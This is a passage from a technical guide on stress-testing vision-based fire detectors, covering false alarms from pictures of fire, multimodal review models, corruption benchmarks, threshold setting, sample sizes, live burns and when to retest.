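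More recent models rely less on texture. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, measured a shape bias of 87% in a very large network. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) studied AI models that accept both images and text, and found that changing only the wording of the question could shift one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%. The small networks in many fire cameras are more similar to ResNet-50 than to these models, so the older result probably describes them better.

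The research suggests the following predictions for pictures of fire. They apply when the picture is near enough for its details to be visible, and no one has tested them on a fire detector.

| Depiction | What it keeps | If the model relies on colour and texture | If the model relies on outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Colour, texture and outline | False alarm likely | False alarm likely |
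| Watercolour | Colour, some texture, usually outline | False alarm likely | False alarm possible |
| Line sketch | Outline | False alarm unlikely | False alarm possible |
| Abstract orange wash | Colour and some texture | False alarm possible | False alarm unlikely |

Cats and elephants have fairly constant outlines, while a flame changes shape several times a second. A network trained on fires might therefore learn even less about outline than one trained on animals. If so, sketches of fire would cause few false alarms in dedicated fire detectors, and watercolours would cause more.

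Researchers have built several collections to test whether models trained on photographs also recognise artwork. ImageNet-Sketch contains about 50,000 black-and-white sketches of the thousand categories in ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 of those categories. ImageNet's categories include candles, torches and volcanoes, but not fire itself. DomainNet has a campfire category among its 345, and its roughly 600,000 images come in six styles, including photographs, paintings and sketches.

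Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) used the first two collections to test CLIP, a model that learned from pictures paired with text from the internet. They compared it with ResNet-101, an older type of network trained on ImageNet.

| Test images | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% |

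CLIP and ResNet-101 were equally accurate on photographs, but CLIP was far better at recognising artwork. That is an improvement for most purposes, but it could cause false reports in a fire alarm, because a model scores well on these tests by giving a drawing of a volcano the same label as a real volcano. An alarm using ResNet-101 would avoid false reports from most sketches, but only because the model fails to recognise them.

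Fire detection systems have begun to include models of the same family. *FAN-TAST-IC* (Gragnaniello, Sansone and Vento, 2026) combines a small object detector with the image-processing part of a pretrained model that links pictures and text. Such a component may recognise a sketch of a campfire that an older fire classifier would not have detected. It may also have learned the difference between the phrases "a sketch of a campfire" and "a photo of a campfire". An alarm could use that difference to reject the sketch, but only if its developers explicitly designed it to do so.

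Campfire sketches usually show crossed logs as well as flames, so a model could score well in DomainNet's campfire category without recognising drawn flames. A tester could check for this by erasing the logs from some sketches and the flames from others.

### Multimodal models as a second check

General-purpose multimodal models, which accept images and text, are an obvious candidate for telling a picture of a fire from a real fire because they can take the whole scene into account, including the frame around a painting or the stand under a television. Gragnaniello and Greco (2025), in *FOCUS*, use one as the last of three steps. A detector proposes regions that may contain fire, a motion filter rejects some of them, and the multimodal model uses knowledge of the site to confirm or reject the alarm. They report better results than earlier methods in every type of scene they considered.

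In *Real-Time Fire Detection From Video Surveillance Cameras*, Carletti, Greco and Saggese (2026) compared several real-time methods on the two largest video benchmarks for fire. They list light use of such models, careful training and analysis over time among the things that improve results. They also call for further research on better confirmation steps, which suggests that the existing ones still make too many errors.

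*SAFIRE* comes closest to testing whether these models can tell a depiction of fire from a real one. It has about 20 multiple-choice questions for each of 9,668 images, including "Is this a real fire scene or just an icon or sketch?" Ten freely available models answered an average of 61.9% of all the questions correctly. Six volunteers averaged 82.5% on a random sample of 700.

The paper reports no separate score for the question about icons and sketches. Even a high score might mean little, because the instruction to avoid symbolic images should have left mostly real fires, and a model that always answered "real fire" would be right nearly every time. A fair test would need about as many depictions as real fires.

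Some of the benchmark's own answers are wrong about whether a fire is real or symbolic. A multimodal model wrote the original answers, and a newer one, GPT-5.4, checked and corrected them. Three other models then answered each question, and people reviewed the cases in which the models disagreed with one another or with the recorded answer. Li and colleagues had people audit 2,800 of the final answers and found that 12.9% were wrong. Of those errors, 8.4% involved confusing a real fire with a symbolic one. One icon of a fire was still labelled as a literal fire after all these checks.

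These percentages correspond to about 30 of the 2,800 answers, or 1%, but most questions concern other matters, such as the colour of the smoke. If the audit covered all the questions evenly and all 30 errors came from the two that directly ask whether the fire is literal, the error rate on those two would be about 11%. The rate could be lower, since some of the errors may have been in answers to other questions.

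The wrong labels also affect the comparison with people. If 12.9% of the recorded answers are wrong, someone who answered every question correctly would score about 87%. The volunteers' 82.5% is close to that, and the models' 61.9% is well below it. All ten models had between 8 and 38 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single well-equipped computer, and larger commercial models would probably do better. Letting a model reason before answering made little difference, lowering one model's score by 2.7 points and raising another's by 0.3.

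Training on fire images helps more. Liu and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model on DetectiumFire's captions, which raised its accuracy at grading a fire's severity from 56% to 84%. Such a model could stop a birthday candle from triggering an alarm. But Liu and colleagues don't report how many of the remaining errors were dangerous fires graded as harmless, the most important number for a second check.

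A model that reviews alarms can also reject real fires. In *SmokeBench*, GPT-4o recognised 93% of the largest smoke plumes but only 53% of the smallest, and the figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 88% and 44%. If either model made the final decision, a system might discard about half the small plumes its detector had correctly found. Both models are now old, but the newer ones that Zhao and colleagues tested in 2026 also missed many smoke frames.

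The wording of the prompt also matters. *SmokeBench* instructs each model to "Detect if the image contains smoke", so a model that answered "true" for a painting of a smoking chimney would be correctly following that instruction. The prompt for an alarm should instead tell the model to judge whether something in the room is burning, and whether the flames or smoke might be in a picture, on a screen or in a reflection.

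The reviewer should receive the whole frame as well as a close-up, because a close-up of a televised fire may look just like one of a real fire, while the whole frame shows the television. A picture of the same room from the day the detector was installed would help with paintings, because it would show the painting already on the wall, but it wouldn't help with a television that was off that day.

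If the reviewing model rejects an alarm, for example because it classifies the fire as a flame on a screen, the system could send the image to a guard instead of cancelling the alarm, and sound the general alarm if nobody responds within a short deadline. This would limit the harm from wrongly rejecting a real fire.

### A matched test in one room

A direct test would place a real flame and several depictions of it in the same room. Researchers would first film a small, safe fire with the camera under test and a better camera beside it. They would print one frame of the better recording as a photograph and play a short section of the recording on a screen. An artist would copy the same frame as a watercolour and a line sketch, so that all the depictions showed the same flame in the same shape.

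Each would take its turn where the real fire had burned, scaled so that the flame appeared the same size to the camera. The researchers would also need some controls:

- An empty frame and a switched-off screen would show whether the object itself affects the result.
- A copy of the watercolour without the flame would show whether the detector reacts to the rest of the painting.
- A still image on the screen would separate the effect of movement from that of a glowing display.
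- A real flame beside each depiction would show whether the picture makes the detector miss a fire.

A flame's brightness is harder for a picture to match. A candle flame has a luminance of about 10,000 candelas per square metre. White paper reaches only about 130 at 500 lux, which Bosch gives as a typical light level for an office, so the flame is roughly 80 times as bright as the brightest part of a printed photograph. In a storage building, which Bosch puts at 50 lux, the flame is about 800 times as bright. Ordinary screens reach a few hundred candelas per square metre.

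A real flame usually overexposes part of the image and lights up its surroundings, which could help a detector tell it from a picture of fire. But automatic exposure can hide this difference by brightening a dim room until a poster looks vivid. The researchers should therefore run the test with both the camera's normal settings and a fixed exposure, and repeat it in bright and dim light and at two or three distances.

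For each run, they would record the network's score in every frame and whether the alarm sounded. Together, these would show which part of the system had rejected the picture. If the photograph scored high but set off no alarm, a later filter, probably the motion check, would have stopped it. If the film then triggered an alarm, the system would be relying on movement to tell pictures from fires. High scores for the watercolour and low ones for the sketch would suggest that the network relies on colour and texture.

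One flame and one artist wouldn't be enough for a general conclusion. If 30 different fires were each copied in every medium, a detector that ignored all 30 watercolours could still have an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 10% for such paintings. Showing the same watercolour 30 times would provide much less evidence, because the detector would probably respond the same way each time.

### Fires behind glass and in mirrors

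If the test reveals many false alarms, the natural remedy is to add pictures of fire to the training set and label them harmless. But the network may then learn to recognise the frame instead of the difference between pictured and real fire. Framed pictures have straight edges, and many have reflections on their glass. Windows, glazed doors, oven doors and mirrors share these features, so the network may miss a real fire that the camera sees through or in one of them.

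A simple example shows how this could happen. Let *f* be 1 if a region looks like a flame, and *g* be 1 if it has a frame or glare around it. After training on many framed pictures, a network might calculate its raw score as

*z* = −3 + 6*f* − 5*g*.

The detector gives an unframed flame a score of 3, which corresponds to a 95% probability of fire, and a framed painting of a flame a score of −2, or 12%. It also gives a real fire behind a glazed door a score of −2, so it misses that fire. If the test set contained no fires behind glass, the training would appear to have worked.

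Whether a reflection of fire should be labelled as fire depends on what the detector is for. *BoWFire* (2015), an early method that combined colour and texture rules, discarded the reflection of a fire on the ground while keeping the fire itself. That is right for outlining flames, but an alarm that did the same would miss a fire around a corner if the camera could see only its reflection in a polished floor. In the BRE smoke tests, according to FIA, reflected flames flickered so strongly on the background that the researchers built a box around the fires to contain them, although such light would be useful evidence of fire in a building.

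Thermal cameras can reject paintings, but most of them record long-wave infrared light, which ordinary window glass blocks. A fire behind a closed window would remain almost invisible to them until it heated the glass. A system that required a thermal camera to confirm every alarm would therefore reject both a painting of a fire and a real fire behind a window.

Developers can reduce the risk by training the detector on real fires behind glass and in mirrors, labelled as fire, and on framed pictures of other subjects, labelled harmless. A frame would then no longer predict the label. Researchers can check the result by adding three more versions of the real flame to the matched test: one behind a glazed door, one visible only in a mirror and one inside an empty picture frame. The retrained detector should detect these about as often as the original did.

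The harm from retraining a detector to ignore pictures of fire depends on how many real fires a camera would see only through glass or in a mirror, which nobody seems to have measured. If the share were 3%, and retraining cut the detection rate for those fires from 90% to 45%, the overall miss rate would rise by 1.35 percentage points. That is a large increase in missed fires for the sake of ignoring a painting, which the owner could move after the first false alarm.

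If a picture can't be moved, or the problem is a television, an operator can mask that part of the view. Bosch's camera has separate masks for flame and smoke, so a television covered only by a flame mask would probably still trigger the alarm with its smoke if it caught fire. Masking suits a fixed screen better than retraining does, because any loss of detection is confined to a known part of one camera's view. Retraining makes more sense in places like shops and waiting rooms, where pictures and screens change too often for anyone to keep the masks up to date.

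## What a stress test before deployment should contain

A stress test before deployment should cover computed attacks, unfamiliar scenes and the complete alarm system, because a detector can do well in one of these areas and fail in another. Most of the tests can use the same recorded fires. The tester can damage the recordings, hide part of each fire, recolour the flames or attack the pixels, and each time note the network's scores and whether the alarm sounded.

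In *Image-Based Fire Detection in Industrial Environments with YOLOv4*, Zell, Pålsson and colleagues ran a detector on a video of two fires lit on purpose in a warehouse. The detector reported the first fire, which was behind wooden boxes, 12 seconds before the ceiling alarm sounded, and the second 23 seconds before. It also mistook water from the ceiling for smoke and very bright lamps for fire. The lamp error matters more if the water flows only after an alarm, because the lamps are on every day. One video isn't enough to tell how often either mistake would happen.

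Suppose a camera looks down a 40-metre aisle between racks and supplements the ceiling detectors. Before testing starts, the owner should write down which fires the camera system must detect, how quickly, and how many misses and false alarms are acceptable. Otherwise the owner may be tempted to choose limits that the system has already met.

### The eight tests

| Test | Input | What the tester varies | Error counted | What a failure means |
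|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered footage | Normal activity at the site, and real fires filmed in similar buildings | Time of day, lighting, size and distance of the fire | Misses and false alarms | The detector doesn't suit the site even in good conditions |
| Graded corruption | The same clips with noise, blur, haze or compression | Type and severity of damage | Misses and false alarms | The detector needs better images than the camera may provide |
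| Occlusion | The same fires, partly covered by images of racks or boxes | Share of flame and smoke hidden, from 0% to 90% | Misses and delay | Stored goods could hide a fire for too long |
| Chosen pixel changes | Frames altered by an attack such as FGSM or the stronger PGD | Perturbation budget, before and after compression | Misses and false alarms, compared with random changes of the same size | Someone who can alter the video could hide a fire or set off the alarm |
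| Flame hue | The same fires with only the flames recoloured | Hue, at constant brightness | Misses | The detector relies on flames being orange |
| Lookalikes | Forklift lights, low sun through doors, steam, dust, orange jackets | Brightness, distance, movement | False alarms | Ordinary work will set off the alarm |
| Depicted fires | Posters, packaging and screens, each matched with a real flame | Medium, size, movement | False alarms, and misses of a real flame beside the picture | The detector can't tell a picture from a fire |
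| Live fires | Small controlled fires in the building or a similar hall | Fuel, position, background, light | Missed fires and time to alarm | Some part of the complete system doesn't work |

The unaltered footage provides the baseline. If a detector misses 10% of fires in it and 14% of the same fires after blurring, the blur has added 4 percentage points to the miss rate.

People who favour worst-case testing would also test blur, darkness and occlusion together, because a detector may withstand each one alone but fail when they are combined. For each fire, the tester can search for the combination that gives the lowest detector score, using only levels of each that the site's cameras have recorded. This search needs the detector's scores but not its weights, so a buyer can run it on a commercial product that reports scores.

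### Graded severity

The usual model for graded damage is ImageNet-C, a collection of altered photographs that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of damage, each at five levels of severity. To score a network on one type, they add its error rates at the five levels and divide by the total for AlexNet, an older network:

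CE = (*E*₁ + *E*₂ + *E*₃ + *E*₄ + *E*₅) / (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + *A*₃ + *A*₄ + *A*₅).

*E* is the network's error rate at each level and *A* is AlexNet's. The average over all 15 types gives one overall score, which was 76.7% for ResNet-50. This is useful for ranking networks, but a warehouse owner needs to know how much dust or blur the detector can tolerate. An average can hide that, as these invented miss rates show:

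| Severity | 0 (clean) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| Detector B | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 32% | 8% |

Detector B is the better choice if conditions never exceed level 4, and a dangerous one if they reach level 5.

The tester should plot the miss rate against the severity of the damage, with a separate curve for each type of damage and a margin of error at each point. A second graph should show false alarms on harmless clips with the same damage. A vertical line on both graphs can mark the worst conditions recorded at the site. The most useful number to report is the severity at which a curve crosses the owner's limit.

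Severity levels aren't comparable between types of damage. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) sets its five levels using standard measures of how much an image differs from the original. At level 5, three models still classified 47% to 54% of ordinary photographs correctly when patches were masked, but only 5% to 9% with Gaussian noise. On a collection of bird photographs, the least harmful damage was either fog or a kind of missing pixels other than masked patches. A plot of test results should therefore have a physical quantity on its horizontal axis, such as the width of the blur in pixels or the share of contrast that remains.

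MMDetection's *Corruption Benchmarking* provides software for testing object detectors on the same 15 types of image damage, with level 0 for clean images. Users can run each type and level separately, which gives the points for a curve. In the published results, the average precision of one widely used detector of everyday objects fell from 36.3% on clean images to 18.2% on damaged ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved their damaged images as JPEG files, which adds slight compression to every type of damage. Anyone who does the same when testing a fire detector should also re-save the clean clips, so that compression affects both the clean and damaged versions.

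Adding more types of damage doesn't always improve a test, because some types overlap. According to *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021), two types overlap if networks that resist one also tend to resist the other. A test with five kinds of noise and one of blur mostly measures resistance to noise. For the warehouse, a reasonable start would be sensor noise in poor light, blur from a dirty or badly focused lens, dust haze and compression.

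At the highest severity, the fire may no longer be visible. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 because the damage often obscures the object. In a fire test, it is better to keep those clips and ask several people to look for the fire. If they can't find it either, retraining the network is unlikely to help, and the site needs a better view or another sensor.

### The threshold and the errors

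The tester should fix the threshold before running the tests, using fires that don't appear in them. Sandireddy describes a simple method for single images. The tester sorts the scores of *n* fire images from lowest to highest and uses the *k*th lowest score as the threshold, where

*k* = α(*n* + 1), rounded down,

and α is the largest acceptable miss rate. With 300 images and a limit of 5%, *k* is 15. If a new fire image resembles those 300, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 301 positions among theirs. The chance that it falls below the 15th lowest is at most 15/301, or just under 5%. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 images, because with fewer *k* is zero and the method would raise an alarm at every image.

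For video, the tester can use the same calculation, scoring each clip by the highest threshold at which the complete system would still have sounded the alarm.

The 5% limit applies to all fires together, so a detector can meet it and still miss a larger share of the difficult ones. Sandireddy's detectors met the limit overall but missed more than 8% of the images that showed only smoke. A warehouse that depends on early smoke detection should set the threshold from smoke clips alone and accept the extra false alarms.

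The test should count misses and false alarms separately. With 300 fire clips and 2,700 harmless ones, a detector that missed 30 fires, or one in ten, and raised no false alarms would still be 99% accurate. The tester should also decide in advance what counts as a miss, for example no alarm within 60 seconds of flames or smoke coming into view. A late alarm would then count as a miss even if the network eventually gave every frame a high score.

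The tester should record how many false alarms occur and how many separate causes they have. A faulty lamp that sets off 50 alerts in one night is one problem to fix, but that many alerts could lead the guards to switch the system off.

### How many clips and how much time

If a detector misses a share *p* of fires, the chance that it misses none of *n* independent fires is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A test of 300 fires with no misses therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes with no misses, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

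Each condition needs its own 300 clips, so eight conditions need about 2,400. The tester can use the same 300 fires in every condition, but then can't treat the combined results as a single test of 2,400 independent fires.

Requiring no misses would also reject good detectors. A detector that misses one fire in 1,000 has a 74% chance of passing a 300-clip test, but only a 9% chance of passing all eight conditions if each uses different fires. Allowing up to two misses in 630 clips per condition gives the same assurance about the 1% limit and raises the chance of passing all eight to 81%, but it increases the total to about 5,000 clips.

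Frames from one video add much less information than separate fires. A common approximation is

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of frames per video and ρ measures how strongly errors in the same video go together, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. With 300 frames from ten videos and ρ at 0.5, the effective sample is about 19. A test with no misses would then show only that the miss rate is below about 14%.

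Published tests often have this problem. The 112 smoke frames that Zhao and colleagues used came from only 17 fires, and allowing for this widened the margins of error on their comparisons by 11.5%. Collections that look separate can also contain footage from the same camera network. Hamdan and colleagues left two well-known collections out of their tests because both contained images from a network that had also supplied their training data.

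Small video tests also leave a detector's miss rate very uncertain. Dumitru and Spînu's complete system missed one of 24 fire clips, so its true miss rate could be as high as about 18%.

The number of false alarms grows with time, so the tester should measure them per camera-month. If false alarms occur at random, at an average of *r* per camera-month, the chance of none in *T* camera-months is e⁻ʳᵀ. For *r* = 1 and *T* = 3, that is about 5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per camera-month takes about three camera-months without a false alarm, or 4.7 if the tester allows one.

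Ten cameras can collect three camera-months of footage in nine days, but those days may not include low winter sun, a stocktake or a dusty delivery. Spreading the recording over the year gives better evidence. A limit per camera can also be too generous for a whole building, since one false alarm per camera-month would mean ten a month in a warehouse with ten cameras. To show that the building will have fewer than one a month, all ten cameras would have to run for three months without a false alarm.

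### Edited and generated images

Nobody can light 300 fires in a working warehouse, so most clips will come from other buildings or be made by editing footage. Editing works well when the tester wants to change only one thing, as in the tests of hue and occlusion. It can also add a fire to footage of a place where lighting one would be unsafe.

*Generative AI for Enhanced Wildfire Detection* (2025) describes how to add smoke to pictures from wildfire cameras. The method sets the transparency of each part of the smoke based on the brightness of the smoke and the background. The researchers also vary the smoke's size, shape, direction, colour and overall transparency, so a few source pictures can produce many scenes. A warehouse tester could add smoke to pictures of empty aisles in the same way.

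A flame pasted into an image doesn't light the racks around it, overexpose the sensor or make the camera adjust its exposure unless the editor adds those effects. Pasted smoke may not drift with the building's ventilation. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) reports that models trained on artificial images often perform much worse on real ones because the objects, surroundings, sensor and scene composition differ.

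Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bio-FlameNet*, had no real fires to test on. They pasted flames onto pictures of biogas plants, making 70% of the flames small, and trained detectors of four sizes on these images. The detectors found 87% to 91% of the flames in other images made the same way, but they could have learned to recognise the edges left by pasting. The result therefore doesn't show how many real fires they would find, and the team lists the gap between artificial and real scenes as future work.

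A tester can measure the gap in detection between real and edited fires by filming about 30 real fires and making an edited copy of each in the same place. If the detector finds 27 of the copies but only 18 of the real fires, the copies are too easy to use for estimating the miss rate. They may still reveal weaknesses if the detector misses even some of these easy copies. The tester should also avoid any software that the developer used to generate training images, since the detector may have learned that software's quirks.

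### Live fires

A live burn is necessary when the result depends on how smoke moves, how the camera adjusts to a bright flame, or whether the alarm reaches the panel in time. It is also necessary for fuels with pale flames and whenever edited copies have proved unreliable. If a fire in a full warehouse would be too dangerous, the tester can use an empty bay or a hall with the same camera, mounting height, distance and lighting.

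Live fires reveal faults in the complete system and show whether the results of the recorded tests hold for real fires. They can't establish a low miss rate, because ten fires without a miss show only that the rate is below about 26%.

Chagger's experiments at BRE suggest several precautions. The smoke detectors gave inconsistent results until the researchers controlled the room lighting, the shadows of people walking past, and how long the detectors had viewed the scene beforehand. In the final laboratory procedure, the detectors viewed an unchanging picture for five minutes before the smoke began. In the hangar, a tarpaulin behind the fire moved too slightly for anyone to notice, but enough to affect the measurements.

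BRE also measured how visible the smoke was by comparing each frame with the one at the start:

RMSE = √(average of (*x*ₜ − *x*₀)²).

Here *x*₀ is a pixel's value in the first frame and *x*ₜ its value at time *t*. Black smoke changed the image only 16% to 24% as much against a black background as against a white one. The warehouse test should therefore include dark smoke in front of dark goods. Three cameras gave different values for the same fire, so the tester should compare only fires filmed with the same camera.

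Some test fires also need to be in places that the camera can't see directly. ISO's 2022 installation specification distinguishes the whole picture from the "active field of view", which excludes masked areas and borders where detection doesn't work. FIA notes that the specification limits the height of hidden space behind obstacles to 10 metres, and calls its rules on such space somewhat arbitrary. A small smoky fire behind the tallest rack would show whether the smoke rises into view in time.

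FIA adds checks for the finished installation. The lighting the camera depends on should stay on during a power cut. If the camera also serves a security system, functions such as tracking people must not interfere with fire detection.

### Results that should block deployment

The limits depend on what the camera is for. A camera that supplements working ceiling detectors can have a higher miss rate than one that is a building's only protection. At a threshold of 0.25, Sandireddy's detectors missed 4.3% and 2.3% of single fire and smoke images. Neither would meet a 1% limit on still pictures, though a complete system may do better on video.

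For the warehouse, any of these results would be a good reason not to switch the system on:

- It misses a live fire in a place it is meant to protect.
- Its miss rate exceeds the owner's limit on unaltered fires, or under damage no worse than the site's cameras have recorded.
- It raises more false alarms than the guards can investigate properly.
- A covered lens or a lost video link produces no warning.
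- Someone without authorised access could alter the video and hide a fire.

Nearly every undefended network will fail a test that uses a strong enough pixel attack, so a failure alone shouldn't block deployment if only trusted staff can reach the video. But a failure should block deployment if the video stream crosses a network that visitors or contractors can use.

Some failures can instead lead to a restriction on where the detector is used. A detector that misses green flames may be acceptable among cardboard boxes but not beside a chemical store. One that fails in thick haze may be acceptable at an indoor site that never has any. The owner should record such restrictions, because a later tenant may store different goods.

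### Matching remedies to failures

| Failure | Remedy to try | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms from lamps, steam or dust | Add footage of them to the training data, labelled harmless | Misses, especially of smoke |
| Misses of small or unusual fires | Add real or generated examples to the training data | False alarms |
| Misses in darkness or haze | Improve the lighting, or add a thermal camera or heat sensor | The complete system, including during a power cut |
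| Fires hidden by racks | Move the camera, or add one facing another way | Live fires behind the racks |
| Misses or false alarms under pixel attack | Secure the video link, then consider adversarial training | Misses on unaltered fires |
| False alarms from posters or screens | Move the picture or mask that part of the view | Real fires near the masked area |
| Scores close to the threshold | Send the image to a person, with a time limit | Time to alarm, and real fires that the person rejects |

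Evidence for changing the training data is mixed. Zell and colleagues twice added 49 pictures of warehouses without fire. When they added them to a small training set, missed smoke images fell from 15 to 5 out of 81, but false smoke reports rose from 3 to 10 out of 97 images. When they added altered copies as well and used a larger training set, misses rose from 10 to 17 and false reports fell from 4 to 1. The pictures seem to have changed how readily the detector reported smoke, rather than how well it distinguished smoke from other things. Chance may also explain part of the difference, since each result came from a single trained model.

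Generated fires have produced more consistent gains. *MFGDiffusion* (2025) reports that adding artificial forest smoke to the training data improved five versions of a common detector on real test images. It also reports that artificial images helped more than the same number of extra real ones, which the researchers attribute to discarding the poor artificial images. In *SCU-CGAN*, Kim, Park and Kim (2025) added fire to pictures that had none and raised a small detector's stricter mAP by 56.5%, which is possible only if the original score was below 64%. Neither result shows how many more fires would set off an alarm.

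Developers should also keep some types of damage out of the training data. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite experiments in which networks trained on one type of blur did not perform well on others. A detector trained on every type of damage in the test may pass but still fail on other types.

The evidence for using a thermal camera is stronger when the fire is hot and in direct view. In the FLAME 3 drone test, thermal images gave far higher accuracy at new sites than colour images. That test was on open land, so a warehouse would still need its own trial, particularly if glass or stacked goods stand between the camera and the fire.

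FIA warns that every camera installation has blind spots and suggests using several cameras facing different directions. Published measurements of how much a second viewpoint reduces misses are hard to find, but a tester can check coverage by carrying a bright marker to each place where a fire might start and noting which cameras show it. If each of two cameras misses 10% of those places, together they may miss anywhere from none to 10%, depending on how much their blind spots overlap.

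Passing doubtful cases to a person can reduce false alarms. *Governance-Constrained Agentic AI* (2026) simulated drones searching for wildfires. Requiring a person to confirm each public alert lowered the false-alert rate from 22% to 6% and increased detection time by less than 5%. However, a simulation can't measure how often a tired guard would dismiss a real fire.

The person checking an alarm also needs a useful picture. *Video system for cargo fire verification* (Willms, Kruell and Shirer) describes a system that shows aircrew the inside of an aircraft's cargo bay. It has near-infrared cameras with their own lights, and heated windows to prevent condensation. A warehouse guard checking an alarm at night would need similar lighting.

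Human review can reduce misses only if the owner also lowers the threshold so that the system flags more fires. A lower threshold can also flag many more harmless images. At the threshold for a 1% miss rate, the better of Sandireddy's detectors wrongly flagged 6.9% of harmless images under the usual scoring rule. At that rate, a camera checked once a minute would send a guard about 100 harmless pictures to review each day.

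Giving a reviewing model an earlier picture of the same scene can also increase false alarms. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the earlier picture helped six general-purpose models find between 4 and 21 more of the 112 smoke frames, but false alarms rose for four of the models, from at most 2.4% of clear frames to between 2.4% and 6%.

### When to retest

A test result applies to one combination of camera, model, settings and scene. Sandireddy warns that a threshold may stop meeting its limit when any of these conditions, or the weather, no longer resembles those in the images used to set it.

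A new camera or lens changes the colours, sharpness and exposure, so the tester should set the threshold again and repeat the tests on unaltered images, corrupted images and live fires. The same applies to new camera firmware that alters the picture and to an untested night mode. Hamdan and colleagues' network classified 95.2% of colour images correctly but 90.1% of near-infrared ones, though the two sets showed different scenes.

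After a model update, the tester can run every recorded clip again, which needs little more than computer time. The most important result is the list of fires that the old model detected and the new one missed. Two models can have the same miss rate but miss different fires, and the new misses may all be in the most dangerous aisle. The new model can also run silently beside the old one for three camera-months, so its false alarms disturb nobody.

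Changes to the scene need a more limited test. If the warehouse adds racks, the tester should check again for blind spots and light a live fire behind the new racks. New lamps, screens or machines require fresh footage of normal work. If the warehouse begins to store batteries or alcohol, the tester should repeat the flame colour tests and consider whether a camera is still suitable.

A pass is weaker evidence when the developer has made several attempts. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-clip test by luck. If the developer makes five versions that are no better and tests each on new clips, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%. If the tester reuses the same clips, the developer can adjust the model to those particular fires. The tester should therefore keep some clips secret, replace them after each failed attempt, and report how many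 attempts the developer made.
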